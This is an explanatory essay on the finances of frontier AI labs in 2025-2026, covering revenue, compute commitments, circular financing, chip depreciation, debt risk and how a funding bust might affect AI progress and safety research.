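Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, expected competition to prevent large profits. In early 2024 he predicted seven to ten models at the level of GPT-4 that year, price wars, little lasting advantage for any company, and modest profits split among the companies. In January 2025 he forecast that profits from AI models would remain modest or nonexistent that year.

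Both forecasts did well for their own years. Many labs matched GPT-4, prices fell sharply, and OpenAI and Anthropic ended 2025 with a combined operating loss of about $29bn. The reasoning behind the forecasts has done less well since. Customers paid Anthropic $17bn in one quarter while much cheaper models were available, which they would have had no reason to do if models were interchangeable. Marcus could reply that Anthropic's operating margin was only 8% in its best quarter, but that was mainly because of spending on compute, much of it for future models. Price cuts played a smaller part.

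### Who is buying

Anthropic has many large customers, but its revenue is concentrated in a few. At the end of September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, and about 250 had spent more than $10m, according to Rijo. Nolan reports that the five largest supplied about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of the year. That is roughly $8.3bn, or an average of $1.7bn each. Losing one customer of that average size would reduce Anthropic's revenue by about 5%, more than the price cuts did in the third quarter.

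Amazon, Google and Microsoft, whose marketplaces handle nearly half of Anthropic's sales, also offer competing models. They could promote their own models or demand a larger commission, but they have reasons not to, since they earn money from Claude's success. Another 5% to 7% of revenue came from customers Anthropic later found to have broken its usage policies, and it can't count on keeping that income.

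Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, a net revenue retention of about 900%. Lorica points out that many of them had spent little at first, and that large customers can often cut spending before a contract ends. He also doubts that software developers are typical buyers. Companies may commission more code when it becomes cheaper, but an insurer that processes claims faster doesn't get more claims to process.

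Surveys of businesses are less encouraging than Anthropic's sales. About a quarter of US businesses used AI, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms did, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, a share that had not risen. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies in which 40% reported cost savings from AI of less than 10%. Altman called corporate concern about cost "the most fair criticism of AI so far".

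Low adoption leaves room for growth, since three-quarters of businesses have yet to start using AI. The flat profit figure is more worrying for the labs. A company may pay for AI for a year or two hoping for savings, but its finance department will eventually ask for results. The survey can't distinguish customers who gain nothing from those who gain a great deal in ways that don't yet appear in profit, such as faster product development. If many customers gain nothing, some of the labs' current revenue is experimental spending that could disappear.

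### David Cahn's $600bn question

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, asked in June 2024 how much revenue would justify the spending on AI chips. He doubled Nvidia's annualised data-centre sales, because chips were about half the cost of a data centre, then doubled the result to give the companies using the chips a 50% gross margin. Even with generous guesses at the largest technology companies' AI revenue, he found that revenue was about $500bn short of that figure.

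Applying the same method to Nvidia's November 2026 results gives almost three times the total. Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $115.8bn, about 93% of it from data centres.

| Step | Cahn, June 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's annualised data-centre sales | $150bn | $431bn |
| Doubled for other data-centre costs | $300bn | $862bn |
| Doubled for buyers' margins | $600bn | $1.7tn |

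OpenAI and Anthropic together took in $27bn in the third quarter, an annual rate of about $108bn. Comparing one year's revenue with the $1.7tn overstates the gap, because data centres built this year have their whole lives, several years, to bring in the $1.7tn.

A fairer test spreads each year's building over its useful life, assumed here to be five years, and adds up the yearly shares. Nvidia's sales had doubled in a year. If they had also doubled in each of the previous years, the data centres now in use would amount to 1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + 1⁄16, or about 1.94, times this year's building. At $1.7tn for this year's building, one-fifth of that total is about $670bn. The two labs earn around a sixth of this. Google's and Microsoft's own AI sales, and better-targeted advertising at Meta, would cover part of the rest.

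This figure is so much lower because construction is growing and most of its cost falls in later years. Even if construction stayed at its current level, the revenue needed would rise to $1.7tn a year within about four years. Cahn's comparison is too harsh as a description of 2026, but it is a reasonable estimate of what customers must eventually pay if construction doesn't slow.

His two doublings are also rough. If buyers accepted a 25% margin instead of 50%, the total would fall from $1.7tn to about $1.15tn. But Nvidia's sales exclude the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, so the true cost of building is higher.

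### Goldman Sachs and the technology executives

Goldman Sachs published a debate on the same problem in June 2024, *Gen AI: Too Much Spend, Too Little Benefit?* The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that within ten years AI would affect less than 5% of all tasks, and would raise US productivity by only about 0.5% and output by about 0.9%. He thought only a quarter of the tasks that AI could in principle do would be worth automating in that time, because many depend on complicated real-world interactions.

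Jim Covello, Goldman Sachs's head of global equity research, asked what trillion-dollar problem AI would solve. He argued that AI was an expensive replacement for cheap labour, whereas the early internet had replaced expensive ways of doing business with cheap ones. In his team's work, AI updated company data faster than analysts did but at six times the cost.

Others at the bank disagreed. The economist Joseph Briggs expected AI to automate about 25% of work tasks and raise productivity by 9% over ten years. The analysts Kash Rangan and Eric Sheridan thought infrastructure spending naturally came before applications, as it had in earlier computing cycles.

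Later evidence has weakened Covello's cost argument the most. At the fivefold yearly decline that Gundlach and colleagues measured, a task that cost six times as much with AI as with a person in mid-2024 would have cost slightly more with AI a year later and about a quarter as much by mid-2026. Covello also said that investors might lose enthusiasm if important uses didn't emerge within 12 to 18 months, but coding agents did emerge. It is too early to judge Acemoglu's ten-year forecast, though McKinsey's flat profit figure is closer to his expectations than to Briggs's.

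One of the main reasons technology executives have given for their AI spending is that building too little would be worse than building too much. Google's Sundar Pichai made this argument in July 2024, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate but falling behind on superintelligence would be worse. This reasoning can be sensible for a company with large advertising profits, but it doesn't show that the investment will be profitable, and an independent lab has no such profits to cover the losses from a mistake.

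The other reason is that customers already want more than the companies can supply. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said in January 2026 that its cloud business would have grown faster if Microsoft had given it all the new chips instead of using some for its own products and research. Google also reported a shortage of capacity and a growing backlog of signed orders. These orders are better evidence of demand than a fear of falling behind, but they depend partly on the labs' prospects. OpenAI accounted for about 45% of Microsoft's $625bn backlog, and it can honour those contracts only if its revenue grows or investors keep providing money.

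## How the computing is paid for, and what happens if funding stops

When a lab orders computing from a cloud provider, the order is added to the provider's backlog and the lab commits to paying for it later. Data centres take years to plan and build, so a lab has to decide in 2026 how much computing it will need in 2029. If it signs a long contract based on that forecast, it owes a fixed cost even if the customers it expected don't come.

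### Anthropic's $900bn of commitments

Anthropic's final prospectus lists about $900.9bn of committed spending on compute and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026). About $70.7bn of it falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of about $68bn.

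This comparison makes Anthropic's finances look somewhat worse than they are, because some of the payments buy equipment that it will depreciate over several years. If Anthropic expensed the full $70.7bn in one year and its other costs stayed at their third-quarter level, about $31bn a year, it would need revenue of about $102bn to break even. Revenue would reach that level if it grew 17% a quarter, and it grew 47% in the third quarter. If revenue stopped growing, Anthropic would lose about $34bn.

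About $447.5bn of Anthropic's commitments is due by the end of 2030 and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045, according to a 2 November amendment to the prospectus reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). After the first 12 months, payments rise to an average of about $116bn a year until the end of 2030, or 1.7 times the third quarter's annualised revenue. Anthropic expects to pay another $150bn to $175bn under contracts that don't fix a dollar amount.

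Anthropic could escape about $213.8bn of this, or 24% of the November total, because those deals carry termination rights or won't start until certain conditions are met. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $441.7bn of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable, including minimum-spend deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. The commitment to Google's cloud alone is about $121.3bn, according to Rijo, and Anthropic must pay the difference if it uses less. Anthropic can still end even these contracts in some cases, such as when the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it.

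A contract that is easy for a lab to leave may be just as easy for its supplier to leave. Anthropic's deals with SpaceX's AI division could bring it up to $84.5bn of capacity through 2029, and Dina reports that Anthropic can cancel most of them. But either side can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice, and SpaceX competes with Anthropic. PitchBook (2026) estimated in June that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost Anthropic $3bn to $5bn.

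### OpenAI's commitments and cash

OpenAI has signed compute contracts worth up to $730.4bn by AIStockWire's count, including about $300bn with Oracle and $250bn with Microsoft. The cancellation terms for most of these contracts are not public.

OpenAI's spending plans are larger still. In a July presentation, it projected that it would spend $856bn on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, compared with the roughly $600bn it had given investors in February (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). The two figures may not cover the same categories. OpenAI expected its free cash flow over those years to total −$278bn, even with revenue rising from about $36bn in 2026 to $350bn in 2030.

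OpenAI's revenue has since stalled. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that its annualized revenue was about $50bn at the end of November, unchanged in two months and about 20% below its internal target. The company expects to use up $45bn of cash in 2026. *OpenAI被困在增长里* (袁心玥, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, adds that this is 80% more than OpenAI expected at the start of the year, and that it expects to use another $40bn in 2027. OpenAI also cut the target for its latest funding round from $30bn to $20bn, and had raised only about $11bn by 6 November.

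It isn't about to run out of money, though. A person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it had $130bn on its balance sheet. That would last until about the middle of 2029 if it is all cash and the July projection holds for the later years. But that projection assumed that revenue would grow almost tenfold in four years.

### How circular financing works

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, which then buys the supplier's products. The best-known example began in September 2025, when Nvidia signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100bn in OpenAI as OpenAI deployed at least 10 gigawatts of data centres that use Nvidia's chips.

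For each gigawatt, Nvidia would pay OpenAI about $10bn for shares, and OpenAI would put the money towards computing. Nvidia would then sell about $35bn of equipment for the data centre, based on an estimate its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had given the month before. It would record $35bn of revenue and list its $10bn as an investment rather than a discount. The funding is only partly circular, because the other $25bn has to come from customers, lenders or other investors.

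Nvidia bought a $30bn stake in OpenAI in early 2026 instead of making the $100bn investment it had planned, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026).

In October 2025 AMD, Nvidia's main rival, gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI earns this right in stages as it deploys up to six gigawatts of AMD chips and AMD's share price reaches set targets. The arrangement works like a rebate, except that AMD's shareholders pay for it. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to take another 457 megawatts of AMD capacity from the cloud company TensorWave over six years, equal to about 8% of the six gigawatts (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*).

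OpenAI promised to pay Oracle about $300bn for computing. Oracle raises money to build the data centres and fills them with chips from Nvidia, which owns part of OpenAI. On 20 November 2026, after raising $20bn in debt and shares, Oracle announced that it had all the funding it needed for the contract, including finance from its vendors (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). Oracle can therefore afford to build the data centres, but this doesn't show that OpenAI can afford to use them.

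### Suppliers and the Anthropic flotation

Anthropic itself sold 956 million shares at $83 each in the initial sale of its flotation, raising about $79bn before fees. Alongside the flotation, it planned to sell $26bn of shares privately to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC. All of these companies make chips or memory, or sell computing.

In July, AMD pledged to invest up to $5bn in Anthropic, which buys its chips. As part of that pledge, AMD was due to buy about $2.5bn of Anthropic's shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists About $2.5 Billion AMD Stock Purchase* (2026). Weeks after the pledge, AMD borrowed $4.75bn in its biggest bond sale, according to Stanciuc's *AMD raises $4.75bn in its biggest ever bond sale* (2026).

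The flotation and the placement would give Anthropic about $236bn, including the $131bn that Mowshowitz says it already had. Even with no income from customers, that would cover more than three years of commitments at the coming year's rate, or about two years at the average rate for the rest of the decade.

### Is the demand real?

Circular deals make it harder to tell how much demand there is, because a customer spending its supplier's money hasn't shown that the product is worth the price. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (November 2026) warned that circular financing "is making intrinsic demand hard to gauge". The deals also concentrate losses. If OpenAI failed, Nvidia would lose both a large customer and the value of its stake.

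Outsiders struggle even to list the connections between Anthropic and its partners. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 relationships, only four of which both sides named. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes differed by $15.7bn.

Supplier finance is common in other industries, though, and doesn't by itself show that demand is fake. Carmakers, for example, lend to people who buy their cars. The main question is whether people outside the circle eventually pay enough. Anthropic's customers paid it $33.2bn in the first nine months of 2026, more than the whole supplier placement, and its operations generated cash, so supplier money adds to a business that customers largely support. OpenAI also has many customers, but their payments fall far short of its spending, so it depends much more on investors,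 including its suppliers.

Lending by suppliers to their customers can fail, as it did for Lucent, a telecoms equipment maker. In 1998 it agreed to lend up to $2bn to Winstar, a young network company that bought its equipment. Winstar went bankrupt in 2001, leaving Lucent with bad loans and lost sales.

### How long the chips last

Profits across the industry depend on how long companies assume their chips will stay useful. A company that buys $60bn of chips records $10bn of depreciation a year if it expects them to last six years, and $20bn if it expects three.

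Suppose a company buys chips for $60bn and they earn $18bn a year after electricity and other running costs. If it spreads the purchase cost over six years, it reports a yearly profit of $8bn. If it spreads the cost over three, it reports a yearly loss of $2bn, although it has the same cash either way. Whether it recovers the $60bn depends on how long the chips keep earning money. At the same yearly rate, they bring in $108bn over six years, but only $54bn if they become worthless after three.

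Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crisis, argued in November 2025 that the largest technology companies were overestimating how long their computing equipment would stay useful. He pointed out that Nvidia's products have a two- to three-year cycle, and estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176bn between 2026 and 2028.

An old chip still has value after a new one comes out, and rental prices are a better guide to that value. Those prices have moved in both directions. Amazon cut prices for some machines with older Nvidia chips by up to 45% in June 2025, then in January 2026 raised the price of reserving machines with H200 chips, which came out in 2024, by about 15%. CoreWeave, a company that rents out Nvidia chips, said in November 2025 that it had re-rented a batch of H100s from 2022 at 95% of the original price. CoreWeave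 has an interest in saying so, but Anthropic's costly short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026 also suggests a shortage, because spare capacity would be cheap in a glut.

So far, a three-year life for chips looks too short. But the evidence comes from a period when demand for chips exceeded supply, and supply may have caught up by the time chips bought in 2026 reach their fourth year, in 2029 or 2030.

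Old chips would probably keep running even if funding stopped. A chip that draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, uses about 11 cents of electricity an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Its owner would rather rent it out for 50 cents an hour than switch it off, even if the loan payments on it are $1.50 an hour.

### How debt could spread a shock

Lenders now finance much of the labs' computing. In August 2026, Broadcom was in talks with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, among others, to raise more than $60bn of debt to fund chips for Anthropic and other customers, according to *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips* (Dina, 2026).

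A lab's money trouble might spread to other companies through their lenders. Suppose a data-centre company earns $2bn a year from a lab after running costs and owes its lenders $1.8bn a year. The lab runs short of money and negotiates a lower price, which cuts those earnings by 20% to $1.6bn. The company can't pay its lenders, so they take over the chips and rent them out for whatever they can get. Rents fall elsewhere too, which makes other companies' chips worth less as security for their loans. Lenders then charge those companies more or refuse to lend.

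The shock could also start with the lenders, and it would affect even financially healthy labs. A lab would lose expected capacity if its supplier could no longer finish a data centre. Chipmakers with falling sales would have less to invest in labs. A lab with minimum-spend contracts would keep paying the old price for computing while competitors rented repossessed chips cheaply. Anthropic's long-term contracts, which save it money during a shortage, could become its biggest handicap if there were a glut.

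In November 2026, Bernstein analyst Mark Moerdler saw little near-term contract risk for the large cloud providers, according to EconoTimes' *Analyst Sees Limited Near-Term Contract Risk for OpenAI's Cloud Providers* (2026). He thought companies that mainly rent out computing were more exposed because they rely on expensive financing and continued demand.

Share prices followed that pattern on 4 December, after news of OpenAI's flat revenue. CoreWeave fell 12% and Nvidia 8%, while Anthropic hardly moved. Huang had also faced a difficult Senate hearing the day before, so OpenAI wasn't the only cause. *“钱”途未卜* (卓 and 陈, 2026) reports that the investor Steve Eisman warned that if either lab struggled to meet its commitments, the damage could spread through the whole AI supply chain.

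### The bubble warnings

The ECB estimated that large technology companies had more than $4tn of commitments off their balance sheets in the second quarter of 2026. These include obligations that can act like debt but that accounting rules don't count as liabilities. The ECB drew parallels with the dot-com and subprime bubbles, but did not conclude that AI was in a bubble. It thought banks had little direct exposure to a fall in AI asset prices but could suffer through their links with investment funds and other non-bank lenders.

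The Bank of England gave a similar warning on 26 November. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank expected the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305bn of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. It also put these companies' total exposure at just over $4tn. That figure includes existing debt (Faisal, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, 2026), so it measures something different from the ECB's figure, and neither is a forecast of losses.

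The growth of debt weakens an argument that the International Monetary Fund's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, made in October 2025. He said that an AI crash would hurt shareholders but was less likely to damage the wider financial system, because companies weren't using debt to pay for the boom. In January 2026 the IMF estimated that a moderate fall in AI share prices, together with tighter credit, would reduce global growth that year by about 0.4 percentage points.

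Professional investors were already worried by November 2025. In Bank of America's survey of fund managers that month, 45% named an AI bubble as the biggest risk to markets, and for the first time in two decades, more of them thought companies were investing too much than too little. Such surveys measure mood, though, and many of the same managers still owned AI shares. Anyone who sold that month did so before Anthropic's best quarters.

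### Railways, fibre and websites

Investors can lose a lot of money on things that turn out to be useful. British railway shares fell by about two-thirds between 1845 and 1850, but the trains kept running. In the late 1990s telecoms companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than anyone needed, and several went bankrupt, but later internet companies used the cable cheaply. Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value after the dot-com crash, but the company survived.

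AI could therefore be useful even if there were a crash and investors lost money. Someone who bought a bankrupt railway or cable network could wait ten years for demand to grow, but chips lose much of their value in that time. The buildings and power connections last longer, so they are more like track and cable.

### What would happen to AI development

If funding stopped, the existing chips and models would still be there, and customers would still pay for the models. The first effect would be slower growth in compute. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute and companies had planned to add 100 more in the next year. If investment halves, they add 50, so the total still grows by 50%.

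Labs would probably cut training before inference, because inference brings in money straight away, but without new training their products would soon become outdated. Labs that couldn't raise money would have to merge, sell themselves or stop competing at the frontier. Google and Meta could keep funding training from their advertising profits, and Microsoft and Amazon from their cloud and other businesses. A bust could therefore leave fewer, larger companies developing frontier AI, even if it slowed progress overall.

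The size of the slowdown depends on how much progress comes from compute. In Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns, Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker modelled the length of tasks AI can complete, measured in human working time. They assumed that better algorithms come partly from experiments that need compute. Using trends from 2019 to 2025, they concluded that the growth rate of task length is proportional to that of compute, so if compute grows half as fast, each doubling of task length takes twice as long. They found that under the slower compute growth OpenAI was then projecting, AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than if the trend simply continued.

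That is a long delay from a planned slowdown, and a crash could cause a longer one. But the model excludes the possibility that AI speeds up its own development without more compute. Anthropic thinks something close to this may happen soon. Rijo reports that the company warned in its November filing that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. If AI researchers can find better algorithms with existing chips, a funding stop in 2027 would delay progress much less than one in 2023 would have. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that algorithms were already becoming about three times as efficient each year, which would partly make up for missing chips.

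### Would a bust make AI safer?

The case for a bust is that it would give safety researchers longer to study one generation of models before the next arrived, and give governments time to pass laws before the technology changed again. Much safety research needs far less computing than training a frontier model, so it could continue even if the largest training runs stopped.

Companies short of money tend to protect whatever brings in revenue. Safety teams have lacked resources even when funding was plentiful. In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured to a team working on controlling superhuman AI. The team broke up in May 2024, and Jan Leike, its former co-lead, wrote that it had struggled to get computing power for its research.

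Safety work outside the labs would suffer too. The writer Benjamin Todd argued in May 2024 that a crash in AI shares could reduce donations to AI safety and make people who had warned about AI look foolish. His point about donations is stronger now, because Anthropic's staff hold very valuable shares and the company matches their gifts to charity. If the shares fell by 80%, any gifts of shares still to come would be worth 80% less.

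A bust would probably do more for safety if it slowed every lab at once and left safety budgets intact than if it ruined the independent labs and pushed the survivors to release products faster. Governments could influence the outcome by funding safety research and keeping testing requirements in force during a crash, when companies would be asking for relief.

Fixed commitments create commercial pressure even without a crash. Anthropic owes its suppliers an average of about $5.9bn a month over the coming year. If it held back a new model for three months for safety reasons, it would owe them nearly $18bn over that period, with sales of only its older models to help cover it. Amodei said at the flotation that business pressure would not set the pace of Anthropic's AI development. Mowshowitz noted from the prospectus that Anthropic does not plan to slow down unless the rest of the industry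 does too.
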